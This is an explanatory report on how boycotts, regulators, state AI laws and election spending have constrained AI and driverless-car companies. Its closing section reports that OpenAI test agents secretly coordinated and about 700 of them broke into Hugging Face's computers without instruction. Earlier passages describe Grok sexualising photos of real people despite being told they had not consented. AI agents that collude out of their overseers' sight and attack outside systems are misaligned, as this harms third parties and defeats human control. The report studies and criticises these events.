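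OpenAI fits only part of that description, because the boycott got a great deal of coverage but the company was growing quickly. OpenAI promised the amendment within days, long before it could have known how many subscribers would leave for good, so embarrassment explains the decision better than lost revenue does. The boycott may not have been the only reason, since OpenAI's own staff or lawyers may have wanted the same change.

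Customers usually put little pressure on companies over harm to other people, though the boycott is an exception. Few people who deleted ChatGPT expected autonomous weapons to be used against them. But the circumstances were unusually favourable. Two companies had made seemingly opposite choices on the same day, the dispute was easy to explain, and switching to Claude took minutes. Anthropic had lost a government contract over its limits, and the new customers made up for some of the loss. The company still lists political backlash among the risks it discloses to investors.

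### What customers can notice

Users are good at judging how a model behaves towards them. Within days, they found a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed, and 500 million people will try far more kinds of conversation than any testing team. Users are less reliable judges when the fault is pleasant, as the thumbs-up scores showed.

Users cannot see what happens before a release. In April 2025 no customer knew that OpenAI had released the update despite expert testers' doubts. People learned this only because the company published its account a week later, and by then the obvious flattery had drawn their attention. If OpenAI had instead cut short its tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, ChatGPT would have seemed the same to nearly everyone who used it.

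The changes users won were also fairly cheap for OpenAI. It already had the old version of GPT-4o when it withdrew the update, and the model itself when it brought GPT-4o back. Delaying a new model for months of testing would cost far more.

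## Driverless cars and Grok's sexualised images: regulators with existing powers

Customers can leave a company, but they can't demand its records or order it to stop, as a regulator can if a law already allows it. California used such powers against two driverless taxi companies, Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026. In January 2026, authorities in Europe, Asia and California used existing laws against Elon Musk's company xAI and its social network, X, after people used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs.

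### Cruise and the incomplete video

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The pedestrian fell into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked to a hard stop, but then began to pull over with her underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour, according to the suspension order from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV, 2023), which issues permits for driverless cars.

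DMV officials met Cruise the next day. According to the order, the video they saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked for the full video and received it on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash.

California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists the rules the department relied on, which let it suspend a permit if the cars are unsafe, the company has misrepresented safety information, or its conduct creates an unreasonable risk. Cruise could ask for a hearing, but the suspension would continue in the meantime. The suspension had no end date, so Cruise had to satisfy the DMV that it had fixed the problem before its cars could return.

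A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection but had not told officials about the dragging. Even if that is right, the DMV had good reason to stop relying on what the company told it.

The state's utilities commission quickly suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers too, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*. Within days Cruise stopped running its driverless cars nationwide. It recalled 950 of them in November, and its chief executive resigned. Cruise never got its driverless permits back, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in late 2024. Federal penalties totalled about $2 million, including $500,000 in a criminal case in which Cruise admitted filing a false report. General Motors had spent billions of dollars on Cruise, so losing the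 permits hurt it far more than the fines did.

### Why California changed its rules

The DMV already had reason to worry about Cruise. In August 2023 the utilities commission let the company carry paying passengers around the clock. Within days its cars had blocked emergency crews, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire engine, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, which seemed too drastic, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. The pedestrian was hurt less than two months later.

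The California DMV published draft rules with milder penalties in August 2024 and adopted the final version 20 months later. According to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), it can now limit how many cars a company runs, where they go, how fast they drive and in what weather.

The new rules also require companies to report cars that get stuck in traffic. The DMV had been learning about these incidents from social media and the news. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and were once on hold for 53 minutes. Companies must now answer such calls within 30 seconds.

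Some of the changes are weaker. Police can report a driverless car's traffic violation to its manufacturer, which must pass the notice to the DMV. But according to the California State Assembly paper, the notice carries no specified penalty, while a human driver would get a fine and could eventually lose their licence.

### Waymo's removal from freeways

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and a video of it spread widely. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that on 11 November California's DMV called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from every freeway in the state. The ban covers commercial rides and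 driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

The DMV took only six days to act, but it said that similar incidents had happened on 18 May. Waymo stopped its freeway rides that month, and in June it recalled thousands of cars that could drive past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo later resumed the rides, and the DMV restricted them 177 days after 18 May.

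Waymo's own remedy had failed by then. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury, but the risk fell mainly on construction workers, who weren't Waymo's customers.

Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" but stopped freeway rides in every state (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It also issued a new recall covering all 4,488 of its cars (Chen, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, 21 November 2026). The only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways. Before they can return to California's freeways, Waymo must satisfy the DMV that they reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles.

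The DMV's order is consistent with the power it gained in April to restrict where driverless cars operate. Under the old rules, unless Waymo agreed to a voluntary limit, officials would have had to either leave its cars on the freeways or shut down a service that already provided over a million trips a month in California. The narrower power made it easier for officials to act before anyone was hurt.

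### What Waymo's crash figures measure

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 crashes causing injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for average human drivers. By its estimate, the cars had 841 fewer of these crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%.

Waymo counts its own cars' crashes using the reports that federal regulators require. It estimates the human rate from police records and traffic data in the same counties, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police, and raises the human rate accordingly. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink only to 74%.

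Independent researchers have reached a similar result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles. But its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* shows that the difference in crashes of all kinds varied widely by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

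Critics object mainly to what people infer from these figures. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of driverless cars, told The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that nobody has enough data to draw conclusions about deaths, which would take about a billion miles. At the national rate for all vehicles, 271 million miles would produce about three deaths, too few for a reliable comparison. Waymo agrees that it can't yet report a separate result for deaths. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) adds that comparisons with human drivers depend on how researchers build the benchmark and whether the places and driving conditions match. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) says companies report data so inconsistently that there is no common way to compare their safety claims.

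The human benchmark also leaves out freeways, because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. The 82% figure is therefore little help in judging the driving that California banned. The crash count also excludes a car that enters a closed lane and hits nobody, even if it could have killed a worker. Waymo can be much safer than human drivers on city streets and still be dangerous near freeway construction.

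Regulators have good reason to restrict only the dangerous kind of driving. Waymo's figures imply that average human drivers in San Francisco would have about six more injury crashes per million miles than its cars do. If the DMV had shut down the whole service over the freeway incidents, it might have caused more injuries than it prevented, much as Germany's nuclear closures probably did more harm than good.

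### How Grok's images spread

In August 2025, xAI added a "spicy" setting to Grok's video tool, and a journalist at The Verge found that it produced topless clips of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. In late December, X made it easy to edit other people's pictures with Grok. Many users asked Grok to put women into bikinis or remove their clothes, and it posted the results publicly, where the women and their followers could see them.

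The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a random sample of 20,000 of Grok's images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, or 190 a minute, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The researchers did not examine the prompts, so their estimate doesn't show how many of the images altered a real person's photograph without consent.

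X first blamed its users, warning in early January that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. Punishing users afterwards could not undo the humiliation of the people in the images, and it left the tool unchanged.

| Date in January 2026 | Action | Days since 29 December |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | X limits Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers | 11 |
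| 10 | Indonesia blocks Grok | 12 |
| 11 | Malaysia blocks Grok | 13 |
| 12 | Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opens an investigation of X | 14 |
| 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation of xAI | 16 |
| 14 | X announces that Grok will no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing | 16 |
| 16 | California's attorney general formally demands that xAI stop | 18 |
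| 26 | The European Commission opens an investigation of X | 28 |

X's first restriction did little for the victims. Paying subscribers could still make the images, and people could still use Grok's separate app and website. The British prime minister's office complained that X had turned the making of unlawful images into "a premium service". X's second restriction applied to subscribers too, and the company said it would block such images in places where they were illegal.

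Each authority relied on a different law. Ofcom used the Online Safety Act of 2023, which requires online services to reduce users' risk of seeing illegal content. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The European Commission used the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide revenue. California's attorney general cited several state laws, including one on deepfake pornography that had been strengthened two weeks earlier.

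Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok under their rules for online services and did not need to complete an investigation first. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X had added its new restrictions. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, after X gave it written commitments, but warned that it could block Grok again.

### Whether the restrictions worked

In the most useful early test, in mid-January, nine Reuters reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked for sexualised versions. They often told it that the person pictured had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%). In a second round in late January it complied with 29 of 43 (67%), a fall small enough to be due to chance.

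ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests. Their developers had evidently found a way to prevent most of this abuse, so xAI could not easily argue that it was technically unavoidable.

The reporters made their requests privately. They also found that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing such images in large numbers. X's changes had probably reduced public humiliation more than they limited what a determined user could make. A person can still save a privately made image and share it elsewhere.

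In June, an investigation found that Grok's platform was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). This is weaker evidence about the restrictions than the Reuters test, because a company can stop people from making new images but fail to remove old ones.

Some victims have turned to the courts. In July the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). Such an order could do more than a promise from xAI, because courts can punish a company that breaks a court order.

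### The laws that followed

Part of Britain's legal response to the Grok scandal was already written. In June 2025, Parliament had passed a law making it a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask somebody else to create one, but the government did not bring the offence into force until February 2026. The scandal therefore better explains when the offence took effect than what it covers.

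The scandal also exposed a gap in the Online Safety Act. Ofcom could investigate X, where people shared the images, but said the Act did not let it investigate how Grok's separate service had created them. The government promised to extend the Act to cover all AI chatbots.

In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce safeguards against deepfakes and other illegal intimate images. It was still publishing updates on its Grok investigation in October, nine months after opening it. A large fine could still change how xAI behaves, but for most of the year X faced only the possibility of one.

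The EU's ban on AI systems that make such images has been in force since 2 December. It covers more than one company, so it can stop a smaller service from offering what xAI has withdrawn.

### Does existing authority explain the speed?

Writing a new law takes much longer than using an existing one, even when almost everybody condemns the harm. The European Commission used a law it already had to open an investigation 28 days after Grok's sexualised images began to spread, while the EU's new ban took about eleven months to come into effect. California's law on companion chatbots came almost a year after Megan Garcia sued over her son's death.

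But existing powers don't guarantee a quick response. The DMV could have suspended Cruise in August 2023 and restricted Waymo in May 2026, but both times it let the company try a milder remedy first. The British and European laws were also in force when Grok was making topless videos in August 2025, but regulators didn't respond comparably until January, when the images were more numerous and more visible.

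How quickly a regulator can act also depends on the kind of power it has. The DMV could stop Cruise's cars immediately and make the company prove they were safe. Ofcom has to build a case before it can fine X, so it opened its investigation quickly but took far longer to reach a decision. Counting only the days until each regulator's first announcement understates this difference. Most frontier AI companies do not need a permit to release a model, although the EU can now restrict one afterwards.

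Some of the delay also happens earlier, while the rules are being written. California passed a law in 2012 that let companies test autonomous cars with a driver on board, and its rules for cars without a driver took effect in 2018. The DMV needed only 22 days to suspend Cruise because other officials had already spent years creating the permit system. They did this before many driverless taxis were on the road, when the industry had fewer passengers and less money to lose.

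Identifiable victims probably made it harder for officials to wait. A Cruise car had injured a particular woman, and many of the women in Grok's images could describe what had happened to them. But Waymo's freeway incidents injured nobody, and the DMV still acted within a week of the video. Clear footage of a near miss may be enough to prompt action if viewers can easily imagine the accident.

The low cost of the remedies explains the companies' responses better than it explains the regulators'. Waymo could keep driving on city streets, and xAI could keep selling a chatbot that refused some requests. Both companies went further than any single regulator could force them to, since Waymo stopped freeway rides in other states and X changed Grok worldwide. But California suspended Cruise even though the suspension was expensive for the company.

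Governments may also find it easier to punish a foreign company, because fewer of their own voters work for it or own its shares. This could help explain why Indonesia and Malaysia were willing to block Grok completely. It can't explain California's actions, because Cruise, Waymo and xAI all had their headquarters there. A powerful government can also defend a foreign company, as the EU found when President Trump attacked its fine on Google.

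## US state AI laws, federal attempts to override them, and election spending

California was able to suspend Cruise's driverless cars within weeks because state officials had written permit rules years earlier. No state had similar powers over companies that train frontier AI models, and in 2024 California's legislature tried to create some. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but California and New York later passed weaker laws. Parts of the AI industry then sought a national law that would override or forbid state laws on the same subject, which is called pre-emption, and spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 elections.

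### The veto of SB 1047

SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 calculations. Developers would have had to adopt a safety plan before training, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state board to oversee them, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). The state attorney general could have held developers liable if models they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

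No accident prompted the bill. It would have made developers take precautions before anyone had died.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes, got some, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The state's main business lobby, CalChamber (2024), said the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered California's lead in AI. The Assembly still passed it 41 to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

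In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he promised to work on another approach. He also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are based in California, which gave him an economic reason to avoid upsetting them.

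### What SB 53 kept

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts. In June 2025 they recommended more openness from AI companies, and Wiener based SB 53 on their report. The final Senate vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

SB 53 applies most of its rules to companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. In that incident, a model must also have given expert help with a weapon (such as a biological one), carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with little human oversight, or escaped control. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB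 53*, also requires a company to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

The law dropped SB 1047's audits, shutdown requirement, oversight board and ban on unreasonably risky releases. A company must disclose how far it involved outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to involve any.

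SB 53 kept the size threshold that Newsom had criticised in SB 1047, and its revenue test excludes even more companies from the main duties. His published objection therefore can't fully explain why he signed SB 53 but not SB 1047. A crude threshold does less damage in a disclosure law, because a company wrongly included has to publish a document instead of delaying a product. But the simpler explanation is that SB 53 required much less of the industry.

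The Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, and its allies made the same point in support of it, writing that its requirements were minimal compared with what large developers were already doing voluntarily. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but CalChamber and several technology trade groups still opposed it.

A law like SB 53 mainly stops companies from quietly abandoning voluntary commitments. If a company breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. But a company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic was still able to drop its general promise to pause.

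Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. But the definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer also counts, if it does so in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An AI agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might not count.

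### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. Its sponsors included Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former computer engineer. The bill was shorter than SB 1047 but kept its ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble SB 53.

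| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Compulsory outside audits | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat | 72 hours | 72 hours |
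| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In both states, legislators voted for a power to stop dangerous releases, and the governor then removed it. Legislators in safe districts risk little by supporting a strict bill, whereas a governor is held responsible for the whole state's economy and hears from companies that threaten to leave.

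*A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, the main industry campaign group, opposed the original RAISE Act but accepted the amended one. This suggests that the industry had bigger fears than publishing safety plans. The amendments also weakened the complaint that state laws are a confusing patchwork, since two of the largest states now had similar rules for frontier models.

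### Polls on the bills

Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 both commissioned polls, and each side's results matched its position. A YouGov poll for the Economic Security Project, whose California affiliate co-sponsored the bill, found that 78% of voters nationwide supported it. In a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, 28% of respondents supported the bill and 46% opposed it. The chamber's question described a new state regulator and suggested that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, although the bill covered only models that cost over $100 million to train.

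After the veto, the affiliate, Economic Security California Action (2024), complained that Newsom had ignored "overwhelming public support". But two polls on SB 1047 differed by 50 points, which suggests that most respondents had no settled view of the bill and reacted to the description they had just read.

A less partisan survey still found strong support for testing AI. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) gave 1,202 adults a briefing and the best arguments for and against regulation, all of which experts on both sides had reviewed. Majorities of 59% to 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the claim that caution would hurt innovation, but 79% then favoured making AI programs pass a government test before use. This suggests that people can still support testing after hearing the opposing arguments. The question concerned AI that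 makes decisions in areas such as hiring and healthcare, so the result doesn't show what people thought of SB 1047.

The AI Policy Institute (2026), which campaigns for regulation, polled voters in ten competitive House districts in January 2026. It reported that 81% preferred "regulatory guardrails" and 8% preferred no regulation. Few people choose no rules when the alternative is guardrails, so a senator or governor deciding whether to keep an audit requirement learns almost nothing from this result.

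### The Senate's 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's main budget bill by a single vote. The bill included a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing most of their AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said two weeks later that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted against the bill because of it. Her opposition could have defeated the bill, although Republican leaders might have removed the moratorium to keep her support.

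On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, partly because it was unpopular with the public. Nearly three in five likely voters opposed it in a May poll, including half of Republicans, according to Public Citizen. Echelon Insights conducted the poll for Common Sense Media, which opposed the moratorium. But the House had passed the moratorium, also in May, so unpopularity alone was not enough to stop it. Many voters and at least one member of Congress hadn't heard of it.

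Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, wrote to Congress opposing the moratorium. In late June, 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked their party's leaders to drop it. The governors were defending their states' powers as well as their voters, and their request made it easier for Republican senators to vote against something the White House wanted.

The last compromise then failed over children's safety. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican behind the Senate version, agreed with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. Tennessee had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations. Campaigners objected that the exemptions would not cover any law that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn withdrew from the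 deal a day after it became public, saying the wording could let technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She then proposed the amendment that removed the moratorium.

The opposition was weaker than the final count suggests. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the provision was going to fail, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Senators who had been willing to accept the five-year version the day before had nothing to gain by defending it in a recorded vote.

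The order of events suggests that public opinion made the moratorium risky to support but did not decide its fate. The governors gave Republicans a reason to oppose it that fitted their party's principles, and child-safety groups helped persuade the one senator whose support the compromise depended on to withdraw it. In the May poll, 81% said Congress should not stop states from protecting children's safety and privacy online, far more than opposed the moratorium in general. The moratorium would also have suspended laws meant to prevent AI catastrophes, but those laws had no comparable support.

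### Later attempts at pre-emption

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025 to pre-empt state AI laws, this time hoping to use the annual defence bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). A YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that opposed the plan, found 57% of voters against it and 19% in favour. Trump voters opposed it by 43% to 25%, and about a third had no opinion. Congress left pre-emption out of the defence bill.

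President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband funding. The order also asked officials to draft a national law for Congress that would not override state laws on child safety, an exception apparently made in response to the July vote.

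An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Only Congress can pass a law that pre-empts state law, though a court can strike down a state law that conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. The privacy group EPIC has made this argument against every federal pre-emption move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The threat of a lawsuit or lost funding can still make a state legislator reconsider a bill. The order did not stop New York, where Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

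In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would override certain state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

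The draft federal bill would have pre-empted state laws on the development of AI, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Politically popular laws on how chatbots interact with children might well have survived, because they concern a product's use. SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which are aimed at the largest risks, were the most exposed because they govern how companies build and test models.

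The industry's argument for a single national standard is reasonable, because one federal rule would bind companies in every state and could be stricter than anything California can enforce. But a moratorium on state laws without a strong federal standard removes the existing rules and replaces them with little. It also removes the threat of new ones, which is one of the main reasons for companies to restrain themselves voluntarily.

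As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws, and the leading federal bills on frontier AI would leave stronger state laws in force.

### Money in the 2026 elections

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate its spending with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two rival networks.

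Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state rules. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and other large donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

Public First was set up to oppose it and favours stronger safeguards. Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who runs it, told Brown and colleagues that it had raised $30 million from non-governmental organisations before Anthropic gave $20 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic's donations went to an associated nonprofit on the condition that they not be used for elections. Such a restriction has limited effect, because a group that receives money for its other work can spend more of its remaining funds on campaigns. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million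 of his own money.

Anthropic's donations fit both its stated concern about safety and its commercial interest in rules that also bind its rivals.

### The Alex Bores primary

Bores ran for Congress in Manhattan's 12th district, where the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 would in practice decide the seat. Leading the Future set out to defeat him because of the RAISE Act. Sledge found that the two networks spent $21.3 million on his race, or 42% of the $50.7 million they spent in all the primaries.

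Most of this money supported Bores. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him and that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge's lower total implies about $13 million in support, which is still more than $300 for every vote Bores received.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, 39.1% to 35% with 87% of ballots counted (Strauss, 2026, *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*). If about 2% of voters had chosen Bores instead of Lasher, the race would have been tied, so the attack advertisements could have changed the result. But Lasher also had the support of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and of Governor Hochul, for whom he had worked. Spending in support of Bores may also have hurt him, because his rivals used it to portray him as a pawn in a fight between OpenAI and Anthropic.

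The result did little for Leading the Future's policy aims, because Lasher had also supported the RAISE Act and campaigned on AI safety. Carson had said before the vote that his side would win either way.

Bores warned that the campaign against him would deter other legislators from regulating AI. That may have been its real purpose, because a politician who sees a colleague face $8 million in hostile advertising can avoid similar attacks by dropping a bill. But politicians could also have noticed that writing an AI safety law brought Bores national attention and more money than his opponents spent against him.

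### The November results

After the primaries, the AI networks mostly avoided close races. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Sledge's sources thought the industry had realised how unpopular it was. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end.

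The table gives the results of some of the closer races, mainly from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican), mainly from Leading the Future | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican), from the conservative Alliance for a Better Future | Rogers lost |
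| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican), from the same group | Collins lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican), from Public First | Evans lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her in November, from the pro-regulation Guardrails Alliance | Buckhout lost |
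| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary, from Public First | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary, from Public First | Ricketts won |

Six of these seven Republicans lost, regardless of which side the AI money came from or whether it supported or opposed them. Public First was on the winning side in Colorado and the losing side in Alabama. The results seem to reflect a bad election for Republicans, who lost control of both chambers of Congress, more than voters' views on AI regulation.

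AI most plausibly mattered in the South Carolina race. Annie Andrews, the Democrat, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" in advertisements that linked data centres to President Trump and the cost of living. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million nationwide on advertising against data centres, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). That is nearly twice what all the AI super PACs spent on House and Senate seats.

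Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. These votes are better evidence of opinion than any candidate's defeat, because people were deciding only that question. But residents of the places that held such votes had probably already organised against a project. The results are also little evidence of how much voters support AI safety rules.

### What one election can show about influence

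Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the morning after the election were "AI boosters" on its own scorecard. Judging whether supporting AI hurt them also requires knowing the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. If 85% of all House Republicans were boosters, about 13 of the 15 losers would be expected to be boosters even if supporting AI had no effect. The two parties' average scores were close on four of the scorecard's five subjects and differed sharply only on data centres.

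Super PACs' own success rates are no more reliable, because a group can raise its rate by spending small sums on candidates who are going to win anyway. Leading the Future's founders modelled it on Fairshake, a network of cryptocurrency super PACs that advertised a success rate of about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

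Even the losses in close races don't prove that AI money was useless or harmful. Groups spend most where they expect a close result, so their candidates will often lose, and nobody knows how those candidates would have done without the money. Large donors of many kinds did badly in November. Gioino (2026) reported in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’* that Elon Musk's preferred candidate lost in Texas. Two billionaires also lost races of their own. Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the main campaign issue.

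The election rules out the strongest claims about the AI industry's political power. Leading the Future failed to stop a supporter of the RAISE Act from winning the Manhattan primary, and it lost the competitive November race on which it spent the most. OpenAI's Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The money may still affect what Congress does. A member in a safe seat who received a donor's help can expect it again and may take the donor's calls. That influence would show up in which clauses survive when a committee later rewrites a bill, not in election results. In California, the audits and the ban on unreasonably risky releases did not survive.

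## The 2026 AI agent break-ins: what the companies changed

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act let frontier AI companies write their own safety plans, and neither law bans the release of a dangerous model. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. The agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. Over the following months, the leading companies called for slower development and gave outside evaluators more access, and OpenAI abandoned a model it had planned to release.

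### What METR found

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and were supposed to work separately. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, examine their behavior. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

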